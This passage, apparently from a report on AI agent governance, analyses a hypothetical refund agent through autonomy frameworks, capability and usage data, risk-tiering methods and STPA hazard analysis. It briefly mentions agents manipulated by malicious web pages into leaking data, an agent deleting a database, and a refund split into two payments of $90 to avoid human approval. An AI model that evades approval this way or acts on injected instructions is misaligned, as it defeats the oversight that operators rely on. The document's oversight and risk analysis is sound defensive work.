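A single level has to summarise several things. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, prefer to track three dimensions separately: decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how independently the system runs) and accountability (who is responsible when something goes wrong). A fraud-detection program may scan payments all day with nobody watching, yet have little authority because it only flags suspicious ones for a person. If it starts declining payments itself, its authority rises while its process autonomy may stay the same. For the refund agent, accountability is the most useful addition because Feng's levels do not record who is responsible for a wrong refund.

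Engin and Hand also expect systems to move along these dimensions after approval. If doctors rarely override a tool that is supposed to advise them, the tool has in effect gained authority, even though its formal classification hasn't changed. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals measure how often clinicians override such tools. The retailer could likewise count how often clerks reject a proposed refund.

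One of the thresholds they describe is the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. At one minute per email, checking all of the refund agent's work would take 33 hours a day, the work of more than four full-time clerks. Unless the retailer employs that many, it has crossed this threshold, whatever its paperwork specifies.

The weak point is measurement, and Engin and Hand acknowledge that validated measures of their dimensions are still future work. They list possible components, such as the share of decisions a system makes without approval, and point out that governments rely on constructed measures like GDP. That is a fair argument for trying to build such measures, but a reviewer today would have to invent the weights for each component, and two reviewers could rate the same agent quite differently. For now, the dimensions work better as headings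 for written notes than as scores.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses two axes, autonomy and agency, with five levels each. It adapts its autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues, and its agency axis corresponds roughly to the action space. Legal limits can be placed on these axes. A rule about which data the agent may see restricts its agency, while a rule that reserves a decision for a person restricts its autonomy.

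In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers agree when they rate agents by reading the code that runs them. Reading the code costs less than watching an agent work and cannot cause any damage. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, on five attributes with three levels each. For the actions attribute, the lowest level is conversation only, the middle level is a fixed set of tools, and the highest is the ability to run any code.

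Agreement was reasonable overall. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, came to 0.64. The attributes varied a lot, though:

| Attribute | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| How the agents' interactions are arranged | 0.67 |
| Whether the agents consult a person | 0.65 |
| The environment they run in | 0.60 |
| How well people can observe them | 0.47 |
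| The actions they can take | 0.30 |

The raters agreed least about actions, the part an inventory depends on most. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can write custom tools or add other frameworks, so the AutoGen code alone does not show everything an application can do. Ten applications is a small sample, but the same difficulty probably arises with other applications. A reviewer who builds an inventory from code should have a second person build one independently and compare the results.

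Reading code closely can still correct a false impression. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "never", "terminate" or "always". Under "always", the agent asks a person for input after every step, but if the developer has also set up an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay without an answer. A reviewer who saw only the word "always" would record far more supervision than the agent has.

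Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how agents and users interact. Cihon and colleagues largely concede this. They ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after each mouse click, and say the answer might depend on the actions involved. A reviewer can therefore confirm permissions and approval rules by inspecting the code, but has to watch the agent in use to learn how people respond to its requests.

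### One agent at several levels

A company can give the refund agent a different level of autonomy for each action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme, TGP, that sets this level separately from the permission to take part in an action. At A0 the agent only observes, and at A1 it analyses and proposes. At A2 it acts once a person approves, and at A3 it acts alone within set bounds. At A4 it can also delegate to other agents.

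Suppose the retailer lets the refund agent pay up to $100 alone, has a clerk approve anything larger, and keeps legal threats for staff:

| Action | Arrangement | Role in Feng's scale | TGP level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No approval | Observer | A0 or A1 |
| Refund up to $100 | No approval | Observer | A3 |
| Refund more than $100, up to $200 | A clerk approves | Approver | A2 |
| Answer a legal threat | A clerk writes the reply and the agent finds the records | Operator | A1 |

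Looking up an order without supervision is at the top of Feng's scale and near the bottom of TGP's. Feng and colleagues rate how little people are involved, while TGP also considers whether the action has consequences. TGP's rating is more useful for a risk review here because reading one order poses little risk.

If the retailer described the whole agent as "approver" because a clerk signs off the large refunds, it would hide that the agent issues refunds of up to $100 without anyone reviewing them. If a form has room for only one level, the safest entry is the highest level at which the agent changes anything, in this case "observer". Even a full table can miss combinations of actions. For example, under these arrangements the agent could pay $180 on one order as two refunds of $90, neither of which needs approval.

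### What a model could handle and what its settings allow

The levels in such a table describe how much autonomy an agent's settings allow. Its model may be able to handle more or less than that, and the autonomy people actually give the agent may differ from both. For example, a tired clerk who approves every refund is in effect letting the agent decide alone.

The best-known measure of what models can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains the calculation. Researchers record how long human experts take over a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that length, and find the length at which the chance is 50%.

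The length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. They found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

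Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that METR had earlier put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at nearly five hours. This means the model has an even chance of completing work that would take a person that long, not that it can run unattended for that long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task with little background, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

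Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 support the trend more than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could be anything from about 2 to 12 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

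A clerk probably handles a refund email in a few minutes, so judged by length alone, the job is well within current models' abilities. But a 50% success rate would be useless here, and even 99% would leave 20 mistakes a day. Refund decisions also require judgement, and models do worse at that than at work that can be checked. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

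The retailer would learn more from the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues outline. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The retailer could run this on a few hundred past emails to find the least supervision its agent needs to make, say, 99.5% of decisions correctly. Feng and colleagues report no results, and they warn that starting with no help and adding a little each round could be costly.

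### How much autonomy people use

The most detailed data on autonomy in use comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study. It draws on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude models. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The API data covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could analyse only individual tool calls in it.

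Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

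Experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to approving everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

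This is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. The automatic-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have been readier to let the agent run from the start. Interruptions are also an imprecise measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. The figures also do not measure whether people catch errors by either method.

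The agent also limited its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Across all its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. A reviewer who looked only at approval settings would miss these pauses, and a change of model could make them more or less frequent.

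Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. People were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, where more could go wrong unnoticed, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

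These findings call for caution because all the data comes from one provider, which sells the agents it is studying. Claude made the ratings, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where they could check, Claude's ratings sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits. Looking at calls in isolation also hides risks that arise from a sequence of calls. One call that reads a customer's address and another that sends an email may both seem harmless, even if together they leak the address to a stranger. Anthropic also could not tell real use from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations.

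The 0.8% share of irreversible actions should be interpreted with particular care because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times in one task and can usually reverse an edit. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The refund agent made four tool calls when it handled the broken kettle, and one was an email to the customer. By that standard, a quarter of its actions were irreversible, about 30 times the share in Anthropic's sample.

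Anthropic also compares its results with METR's. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, while the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". The comparison is weak evidence for this, as the company partly admits, because five hours is how long a person would need for the task, while 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. There would be no gap if the model were fast enough to finish a five-hour task in 42 minutes.

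Later data also comes from coding agents. Another Anthropic report uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026, to examine whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through technical work. These users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code records with productivity data from GitHub. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which makes it easier to let an agent continue and check afterwards. A clerk has no such test for a refund, so the retailer would do better to measure how many refunds its own agent issues without approval, how long clerks spend on each approval, and how often they refuse one.

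## Scoring the risk and sorting agents into tiers

Once the retailer knows what the refund agent can do and how much it decides alone, it has to work out which actions need strict controls. In most published methods, assessors score the risk, then use the scores to place the agent, or each of its actions, in a risk tier. Everything in a tier receives the same controls. The scores are only estimates, so the rule that turns them into a tier matters a good deal. Four published methods use such different rules that the same agent can be placed in the lowest tier under one and the highest under another.

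### Ten factors and three tiers of IT tickets

IMDA lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be and five that affect how likely it is. The table applies them to the refund agent, assuming the retailer built the agent and has a clerk approve refunds above $100.

| Factor | Affects | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and tolerance for error | Impact | Payments have to be right, though each is at most $200 |
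| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Names, addresses and past orders |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can write to every field in the order database |
| Reversibility | Impact | Staff can restore a record but cannot recall an email |
| Access to outside systems | Both | Reads strangers' emails and pays through an outside company |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Pays small refunds without approval |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Few steps, but some need judgement |
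| Outside provider | Likelihood | None |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | A single agent |

IMDA gives no scale or weights, so these entries do not add up to a score, but they still help identify what to change. The retailer cannot stop strangers from writing to it, but it can easily narrow the agent's access to the database.

Dayos, the automation company whose IT agent IMDA describes, then sorted its work into tiers. It scored every type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

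| Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | The agent, once the person who raised the ticket confirms |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, corrections to the chart of accounts | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | People only |

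For the automated tickets, a reviewer also audits a sample biweekly. Dayos says this is enough because every action in that group is reversible. That seems too lax for password resets. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back, but the impostor may have read the account's messages by then. An action should count as reversible only if people can undo both the change itself and any harm done before someone notices the mistake.

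If the refund agent's 2,000 daily emails split in the same proportions, it would handle 1,200 alone, seek approval for 600 and leave 200 to staff. At one minute per approval, the 600 would take 10 hours a day, compared with 33 hours for checking all 2,000. The 200 left to staff would take another 20 hours at six minutes each, so the smallest group would need the most staff time. The retailer could not copy the confirmation step, though, because a customer gains from confirming a refund that is too large, whereas an employee who asks for a password reset has little reason to accept the wrong fix.

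Dayos, which sells the platform the agent runs on, reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. IMDA's account gives no error rates and does not explain how the answers to the three questions combine into a tier. The case shows that a company can run such a scheme and save money with it, but not whether the scheme puts tickets in the right tiers.

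A company can also sort whole agents into tiers. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, has five levels of agency based on factors such as permissions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those at the top go to the company's system architects. This is less work than sorting every action, but the refund agent would face the same review for looking up an order as for paying out money.

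### From capabilities to a register of risks

IMDA's factors describe an agent in general terms, so an assessor still has to think of what could go wrong. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) provides a list of possible risks. Its Agentic Risk and Capability framework comes from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency.

An assessor describes the agent in three parts. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. The design covers how agents connect to each other, what each may access and how people monitor them. The capabilities are what the system can do by itself, such as running code, searching the internet or making business transactions. Khoo and colleagues prefer listing capabilities to listing tools because several tools may do the same thing and a single tool may do many things.

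Each part points to entries in a risk register, a standing list of things that can go wrong. An entry combines a part of the system, a way of failing and the harm that follows. For example, an agent that can search the internet may read a malicious web page that manipulates it into leaking data. The assessor scores the impact and likelihood of every applicable entry, each from 1 to 5. If an entry reaches the company's minimum on both scores, it counts as relevant, and the team must add controls for it. The team then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

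Khoo and colleagues assess two hypothetical agents. The first researches a topic on the web and writes a report. They find 38 applicable risks and set minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 relevant risks and 17 controls. Manipulation by a malicious website scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so it stays on the list. The second agent builds web apps for people who cannot program. It has 48 applicable risks, and a minimum of 3 on both scales leaves 25. Deleting a database scores only 3 for impact because the apps run in a test environment, and 4 for likelihood because Replit's agent and others have done it.

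These totals do not match the published register, which has only 46 entries, so 48 risks cannot apply to any agent. Matching its entries to the capabilities the paper names gives 28 risks for the research agent and 37 for the coding agent. An appendix scores the research agent's risks individually and marks nine as relevant, but only three of those are among the ten that the main text lists by number. Perhaps the register became shorter between drafts and nobody updated the examples. Khoo and colleagues repeat the totals in their 2026 conference version. The method's steps are still clear, but a reader cannot reconstruct how 48 risks became 25.

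The paper attributes the coding agent's longer list partly to its lower minimum for likelihood. That difference may matter less than it seems, judging by the research agent's published scores. Lowering the research agent's minimum from 4 to 3 would add nothing to its nine relevant risks, because none of its other risks scores at least 3 on both scales.

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* applies an earlier version of the register to a real fact-checking system with six agents. Six of the 35 risks are relevant, and four of those involve malicious text that reaches the agents through websites, files or badly protected tools. The team concluded that its controls would not stop every such attack, so it also planned to monitor the system for unusual activity.

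Of the 46 entries in the published register, 35 apply to the refund agent, 18 because of its components and design and 17 because of its capabilities. Some are easy to overlook without a list. For example, an agent may use official messages to promise something the company never intended to provide, such as a refund for every late parcel.

The register has no entry for duplicate refunds. Its entry on unauthorised transactions covers payments outside approved limits, and a second $60 refund is within them. An assessor might file the duplicate under misuse of a tool, but would have to think of it first. The register's suggested controls are more helpful, although asking the user to confirm each transaction doesn't help when the user is a customer waiting for money. Another control lets the agent only propose a transaction, which a separate program then carries out, and that program could block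 a second refund on the same order.

### Rare catastrophes and frequent small losses

Requiring a minimum on both scales has a serious drawback, because it lets teams leave some of the most severe risks uncontrolled. A risk with the highest impact, 5, and a likelihood of 2 falls below the thresholds for both of Khoo and colleagues' example agents.

GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* offers three sample thresholds, and two of them deal with this problem:

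| Stance | Suggested for | A risk is relevant if | Impact 5, likelihood 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Healthcare, finance, law, government | Both scores are at least 3, or impact is at least 4 | Kept |
| Moderate | E-commerce, online software, professional services | Both scores are at least 3 | Dropped |
| Aggressive | Internal tools, early-stage start-ups | Impact is at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact is 5 | Kept |

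Companies in the middle row get less protection from rare catastrophes than a start-up willing to take risks. This looks like an oversight, and it affects the refund agent because an online retailer belongs in that row.

GovTech Singapore also ties the impact scores to financial loss. A loss under $10,000 scores 2, up to $100,000 scores 3, up to $1 million scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. A fault that made the refund agent pay the $200 limit on every email would cost $400,000 in a day, which scores 4. If nobody checked for three days over a long weekend, the loss would be $1.2 million, which scores 5. A likelihood of 2, meaning unlikely but possible, seems fair for such a fault. The moderate threshold drops both the one-day and three-day cases, the aggressive one keeps only the three-day case, and the conservative one keeps both.

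Small, frequent losses can score differently depending on the period over which they are counted, which GovTech Singapore does not specify. The four wrong refunds in the earlier example cost $200 a day, which scores 2 for impact, so all three thresholds drop the risk even though it is almost certain to happen. Over a year the same refunds cost $73,000, which scores 3, and the moderate and conservative thresholds keep the risk. A retailer using this scale should choose a period before scoring starts, or a team could get a risk dropped by counting its losses daily.

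The developers' guide is also unclear about the threshold, which it writes as "3*3", with the product of impact and likelihood beside each risk. If the threshold is a product of 9, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 stays on the list with a score of 10, but if it means a minimum of 3 for each, that risk is dropped. The fact-checking example doesn't settle which is meant, because both readings give the same six risks. Even the product threshold would drop a catastrophe with a likelihood of 1, since it scores only 5.

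The simplest fix is to add "or impact is 5" to the moderate threshold. GovTech Singapore encourages companies to adjust the numbers, and suggests trying them on two or three systems to see whether they miss critical risks. A short trial is a poor way to find this flaw, because a rare event probably won't happen during it.

### AURA's weighted average

The thresholds in GovTech's framework decide which risks a team must deal with. AURA, the method from Satta Chiris and Mishra, gives each action a single number from 0 to 100, and can do so while the agent is running. A language model scores the action between 0 and 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy, consent and reversibility, and people can correct the scores. The overall score is a weighted average:

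score = 100 × (u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + uₙrₙ) ÷ (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Here r is the risk on one dimension and u is the weight of that dimension. Each r is a weighted average over the contexts in which the action takes place. Suppose the reversibility risk of a refund is 0.2 for established customers, who can be asked to return the money, and 0.8 for accounts opened that day. If established customers get 90% of the weight, r is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Even before the dimensions are combined, the high risk for new accounts raises r by only 0.06 above the figure for established customers.

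Satta Chiris and Mishra give sample bands for the score. An action that scores below 30 gets automatic approval. From 30 up to 60, the action gets safeguards that depend on where the risk lies, and at 60 or above it goes to a person.

An average can hide one extreme score among many low ones. Suppose an action scores 0.1 on nine of ten equally weighted dimensions and 1.0 on the tenth, reversibility, because nobody can undo it. The average is 0.19, so the overall score is 19, and the action gets automatic approval under the sample bands.

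Changing the weights helps only a little. Reversibility would need about 2.6 times the weight of each other dimension to move this action out of the automatic band, and more than 11 times to send it to a person. One weighting that the paper suggests goes in the opposite direction, giving 50% to universal dimensions, 40% to industry dimensions and 10% to operational risks specific to the action. Even if those operational risks were all at their maximum, they would contribute only 10 points.

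AURA addresses this with an optional measure called the concentration coefficient. It is 200 times the standard deviation of the scores, so it ranges from 0 when all scores are equal to 100 when half the weight is on 0 and half on 1. In the example, nine scores are 0.09 below the average and one is 0.81 above it. The mean of the squared differences is 0.0729, so the standard deviation is 0.27 and the coefficient is 54. For actions with a low average and high variance, Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers, so an assessor who used the whole method should notice the problem.

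However, the sample bands don't use the coefficient, and the paper sets no threshold for high concentration. A company that copied only the bands into its software would approve the action. AURA also allows fixed rules, which usually take priority over its other safeguards. A rule sending every irreversible action to a person would solve the problem, but then the average would not affect the decision.

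AURA saves time by storing past scores and reusing them when a new action exactly matches a stored one. This could be a problem for the refund agent, because a duplicate refund has the same customer, amount and order as the original. Unless the stored context records that the company has already paid, the second refund gets the first one's low score. Satta Chiris and Mishra mention skipping duplicates as an example of a safeguard, but someone would have to set it up.

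The paper's only worked case is a web agent that fills in a sign-up form. It scores 58, just below the boundary of 60 where a person takes over, so the agent stops to confirm the email address and verify the user. The case illustrates the procedure, but no comparison with human judgements or actual losses shows that 58 is about right or that the boundary should be 60.

### TrustX's rule that the highest score decides

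Liu and colleagues designed the TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework so that low scores could not hide a high one. An assessor scores the whole agent on twelve dimensions, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The scores, together with the agent's autonomy level on Feng and colleagues' scale, place it in one of three tiers:

- Low risk requires a 1 on every dimension and an average below 1.5.
- Medium risk applies if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
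- High risk applies if any dimension scores 3 or the autonomy level is the top one, where people only observe.

Liu and colleagues keep the average because they believe it helps separate low from medium risk, but it can never change the tier. If every score is 1, the average is 1, so requiring an average below 1.5 adds nothing. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in the medium or high tier. The average may still be useful for comparing agents within a tier.

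The refund agent's scores could look like this under the same assumptions. The last column gives another score a careful assessor might defend.

| Dimension | Score | Reason | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | Acts alone on small refunds, and staff can intervene | 3, if staff check only once an hour |
| Decision scope | 1 | Decides only about individual orders | |
| Temporal coupling (effects that build up over time) | 2 | One step feeds the next | |
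| Action authority | 3 | Carries out payments | |
| System reach | 3 | Uses an outside payment company | |
| Blast radius (how widely harm could spread) | 3 | Deals with the public | |
| Persistence | 3 | Reads its own old notes on orders | 1, since nobody built a memory |
| Reversibility | 2 | Staff can undo some actions | 3, because of the emails |
| Control authority | 1 | Directs no other agents | |
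| Data sensitivity | 2 | Holds customers' details | 3, since the law protects them |
| Aggregation risk (harm from combining data) | 2 | Collects some details about each customer | 3, since the notes carry over |
| Data egress (ways for data to leave) | 3 | Can email outsiders | 2, if the company filters replies |

The total is 27 and the average is 2.25. With the alternative scores, the total could range from 24 to 31, but the agent is high risk in every case because it makes payments. Assessors could therefore disagree about half the dimensions without changing its tier.

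The high-risk tier is also hard to leave. Suppose the retailer lowers the refund limit from $200 to $20, has a clerk approve every payment and removes the agent's access to everything except the refund field. These changes would prevent most of the possible losses, but the agent would remain high risk because it still deals with the public. At this tier, Liu and colleagues recommend controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and, in some cases, board approval. A company with twenty customer-facing agents would need all this for each of them, and the tier would not help it decide where to start.

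Liu and colleagues expect the objection that their rule is too strict. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property, and that early warnings lead developers to build better safeguards. These are reasonable arguments for flagging a dangerous property, but less convincing ones for using the rule to divide limited time and money, because it flags nearly everything.

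Of the paper's seven sample profiles, one for each type of agent, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code, and changes nothing until a programmer accepts the suggestion, is medium risk because it keeps some memory during a session and sees internal code. But a table of coding tools elsewhere in the paper lists the expected tier for this kind of tool as low risk.

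The sample for payment agents contains a worse inconsistency. Liu and colleagues describe these agents as carrying out purchases and payments, but score them 1 for action authority, which their rubric defines as read-only or advisory. Authority to execute transactions is a 3. Correcting the score moves the profile from medium to high risk. This could easily mislead the retailer, whose refund agent resembles the payment profile. That agent also resembles the profile for autonomous agents, which is high risk and includes customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently. Anyone using TrustX should therefore score the actual agent and ignore the sample for its type, as Liu and colleagues advise.

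### The same agents under both rules

AURA and TrustX use different dimensions, and AURA scores actions while TrustX scores agents. The effect of averaging is still easy to see if we convert the TrustX scores to AURA's scale (1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 1) and weight all twelve dimensions equally.

| Profile | TrustX total | Average, 0 to 100 | AURA's sample band | TrustX tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
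| Autonomous agent | 28 | 67 | High | High |
| Refund agent | 27 | 63 | High | High |
| Tool-using agent | 25 | 54 | Medium | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 23 | 46 | Medium | High |
| Decision support | 17 | 21 | Low | High |
| Payment agent, corrected | 17 | 21 | Low | High |
| Payment agent, as published | 15 | 13 | Low | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 8 | Low | Medium |
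| Code completion | 14 | 8 | Low | Medium |

Averaging the scores understates the risk of some agents. The physical agent has the highest score for autonomy, action authority, blast radius and reversibility, and an agent with those scores can injure people without anyone stopping it. Averaging still puts it in the medium band, below a tool-using agent, because its low risk on dimensions such as data egress brings down its overall score. The corrected payment agent would get automatic approval even though it can move money.

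Taking the maximum avoids those mistakes but puts many agents in the top tier. A self-driving car ends up in the same tier as a program that uses patient records to advise a doctor, although the doctor still makes the decision.

The two rules also respond differently to scoring errors. If an agent deserves a 2 on every dimension, and an assessor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each one, the chance of at least one wrong 3 among twelve dimensions is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The maximum rule would therefore put nearly half of such agents in the top tier by mistake, and adding more dimensions would make this worse. Under averaging, one wrong 3 would raise the score by only about 4 points out of 100. But averaging is more sensitive when assessors disagree about many dimensions at once. For example, the refund agent's alternative scores put its average anywhere from 50 to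 79, which covers both the medium and high bands.

Averaging makes sense when the harms are similar and add up, as with several small sources of wasted money. Taking the maximum makes sense when one bad property is enough to cause an unacceptable loss. Most agents have risks of both kinds, so a company could let a few dimensions decide the tier by themselves and average the rest. For the refund agent, the deciding dimensions might be reversibility and the total it can pay out in a day. Under GovTech's conservative threshold, a severe impact is likewise enough by itself to keep a risk on the list.

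None of these calculations would catch a $180 refund split in two to avoid approval. Finding failures that arise from combined steps takes a different kind of analysis.

### Whether two assessors would agree

A tier is of little use if it depends on who fills in the form, but none of the four methods comes with a reported test of whether assessors agree.

IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, which suggests that practitioners find the factors sensible. The framework has no scores for assessors to agree on. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated their framework empirically, and Satta Chiris and Mishra offer only the sign-up example. Liu and colleagues admit that users may interpret their rubric differently and reach different results, and they ask readers to suggest improvements to the definitions.

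The nearest thing to a validation study is a small trial of ARCvisor, a web tool that automates GovTech's framework (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025). A language model reads a description of the agent or its code, selects the capabilities that apply, and proposes impact and likelihood scores, with reasons, for a person to review. Governance and engineering staff tried the tool on agents that their organisation was considering. They rated it 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all of them said it more than halved the time an assessment takes. One participant noticed that it had missed a capability.

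These are opinions about a tool, collected inside the organisation that made it, and Foo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They did not have two people assess the same agent independently. Close agreement between two people using the tool might have meant little anyway, because both would have started from the model's proposed scores. A fairer test would have each person score the agent before seeing any suggestion.

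Some evidence suggests that raters would not always agree. In the appendix on the research agent, Khoo and colleagues score the impact of one risk, the lack of records for investigating a failure, as 1 in one row and 2 in another. Both scores are below the threshold, so the list of risks stays the same, but a one-point difference elsewhere could add or remove a risk. Liu and colleagues' payment agent is a more serious case because the people who wrote the rubric did not follow it. Cihon and colleagues' raters also agreed least about what agents could do, and all four methods depend on that information.

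The retailer can run its own test with little effort. Two people who have read the same inventory score the refund agent separately, without seeing the tier their scores produce. They then compare the scores one dimension at a time. If one gives persistence a 1 and the other a 3, they have probably found a fact that the inventory left unclear, in this case whether notes on an order count as memory. They should write down the answer so that the next assessor scores it the same way. A disagreement about likelihood is harder to settle by discussion, and the retailer may need to test the agent to find out how often it makes the mistake.

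## Analysing hazards across the whole system

A risk score describes an agent or one of its actions, so it can miss losses that come from several actions that each look acceptable alone. For example, the refund agent might pay $180 as two refunds of $90 and so avoid a clerk's approval. To find these combinations in advance, an analyst has to study how the agent, its tools and the people around it affect one another.

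### Correct steps with a harmful result

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar clashes. It has tools to list events with their details, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, when they already have a work meeting. The agent notices the clash and offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment.

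The harm came from information about the appointment passing from the calendar to the email tool, without any attack or malfunction. The agent had to read the calendar to find the clash, the user wanted the meeting moved, and the colleagues needed to know the new time. The email was arguably a mistake, since a tactful assistant would have left out the reason for the change. But nothing in the system marked the appointment as private, and the email tool sends whatever text it receives. A reviewer who tested the three tools separately would have found nothing wrong.

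A second model could check outgoing emails for sensitive details. Doshi and colleagues point out that developers would first have to anticipate such leaks, and that the checking model might still miss a sensitive appointment or block a harmless email.

Engineers knew long before AI agents that accidents can happen even when a device works as its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries with the engines off, the device disabled them, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

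### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Engineers in fields such as aviation use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such interactions. STPA treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines must keep a system within certain limits. An accident can happen because a part breaks, but also because a working part receives the wrong command or acts on wrong information.

The analyst starts with losses, the outcomes that the people involved cannot accept. For the refund agent, one loss is the company paying money it does not owe, and another is a customer not receiving money they are owed. A full analysis would also list leaked personal details as a loss.

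Next come the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to choose states that the company can control and not to mention faulty parts, because naming one cause this early makes it easy to overlook others. They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The refund agent's losses lead to two:

- H1: The company has paid more on an order than it owes at that point.
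- H2: The company owes a refund and has not paid it on time.

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. Payments on an order must never exceed what the company owes, and the company must pay every refund it owes on time.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The refund agent sends refund requests to the payment system, which pays through an outside company and returns a confirmation. Clerks approve refunds above $100, and managers write the agent's instructions and can suspend payments. Warehouse staff scan the goods that customers send back. Every controller in the diagram relies on a process model, which is the information it has about the state of the system. For the agent, this is whatever text the scaffolding has given the language model. If that information is wrong, a reasonable command can cause harm.

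For each command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe:

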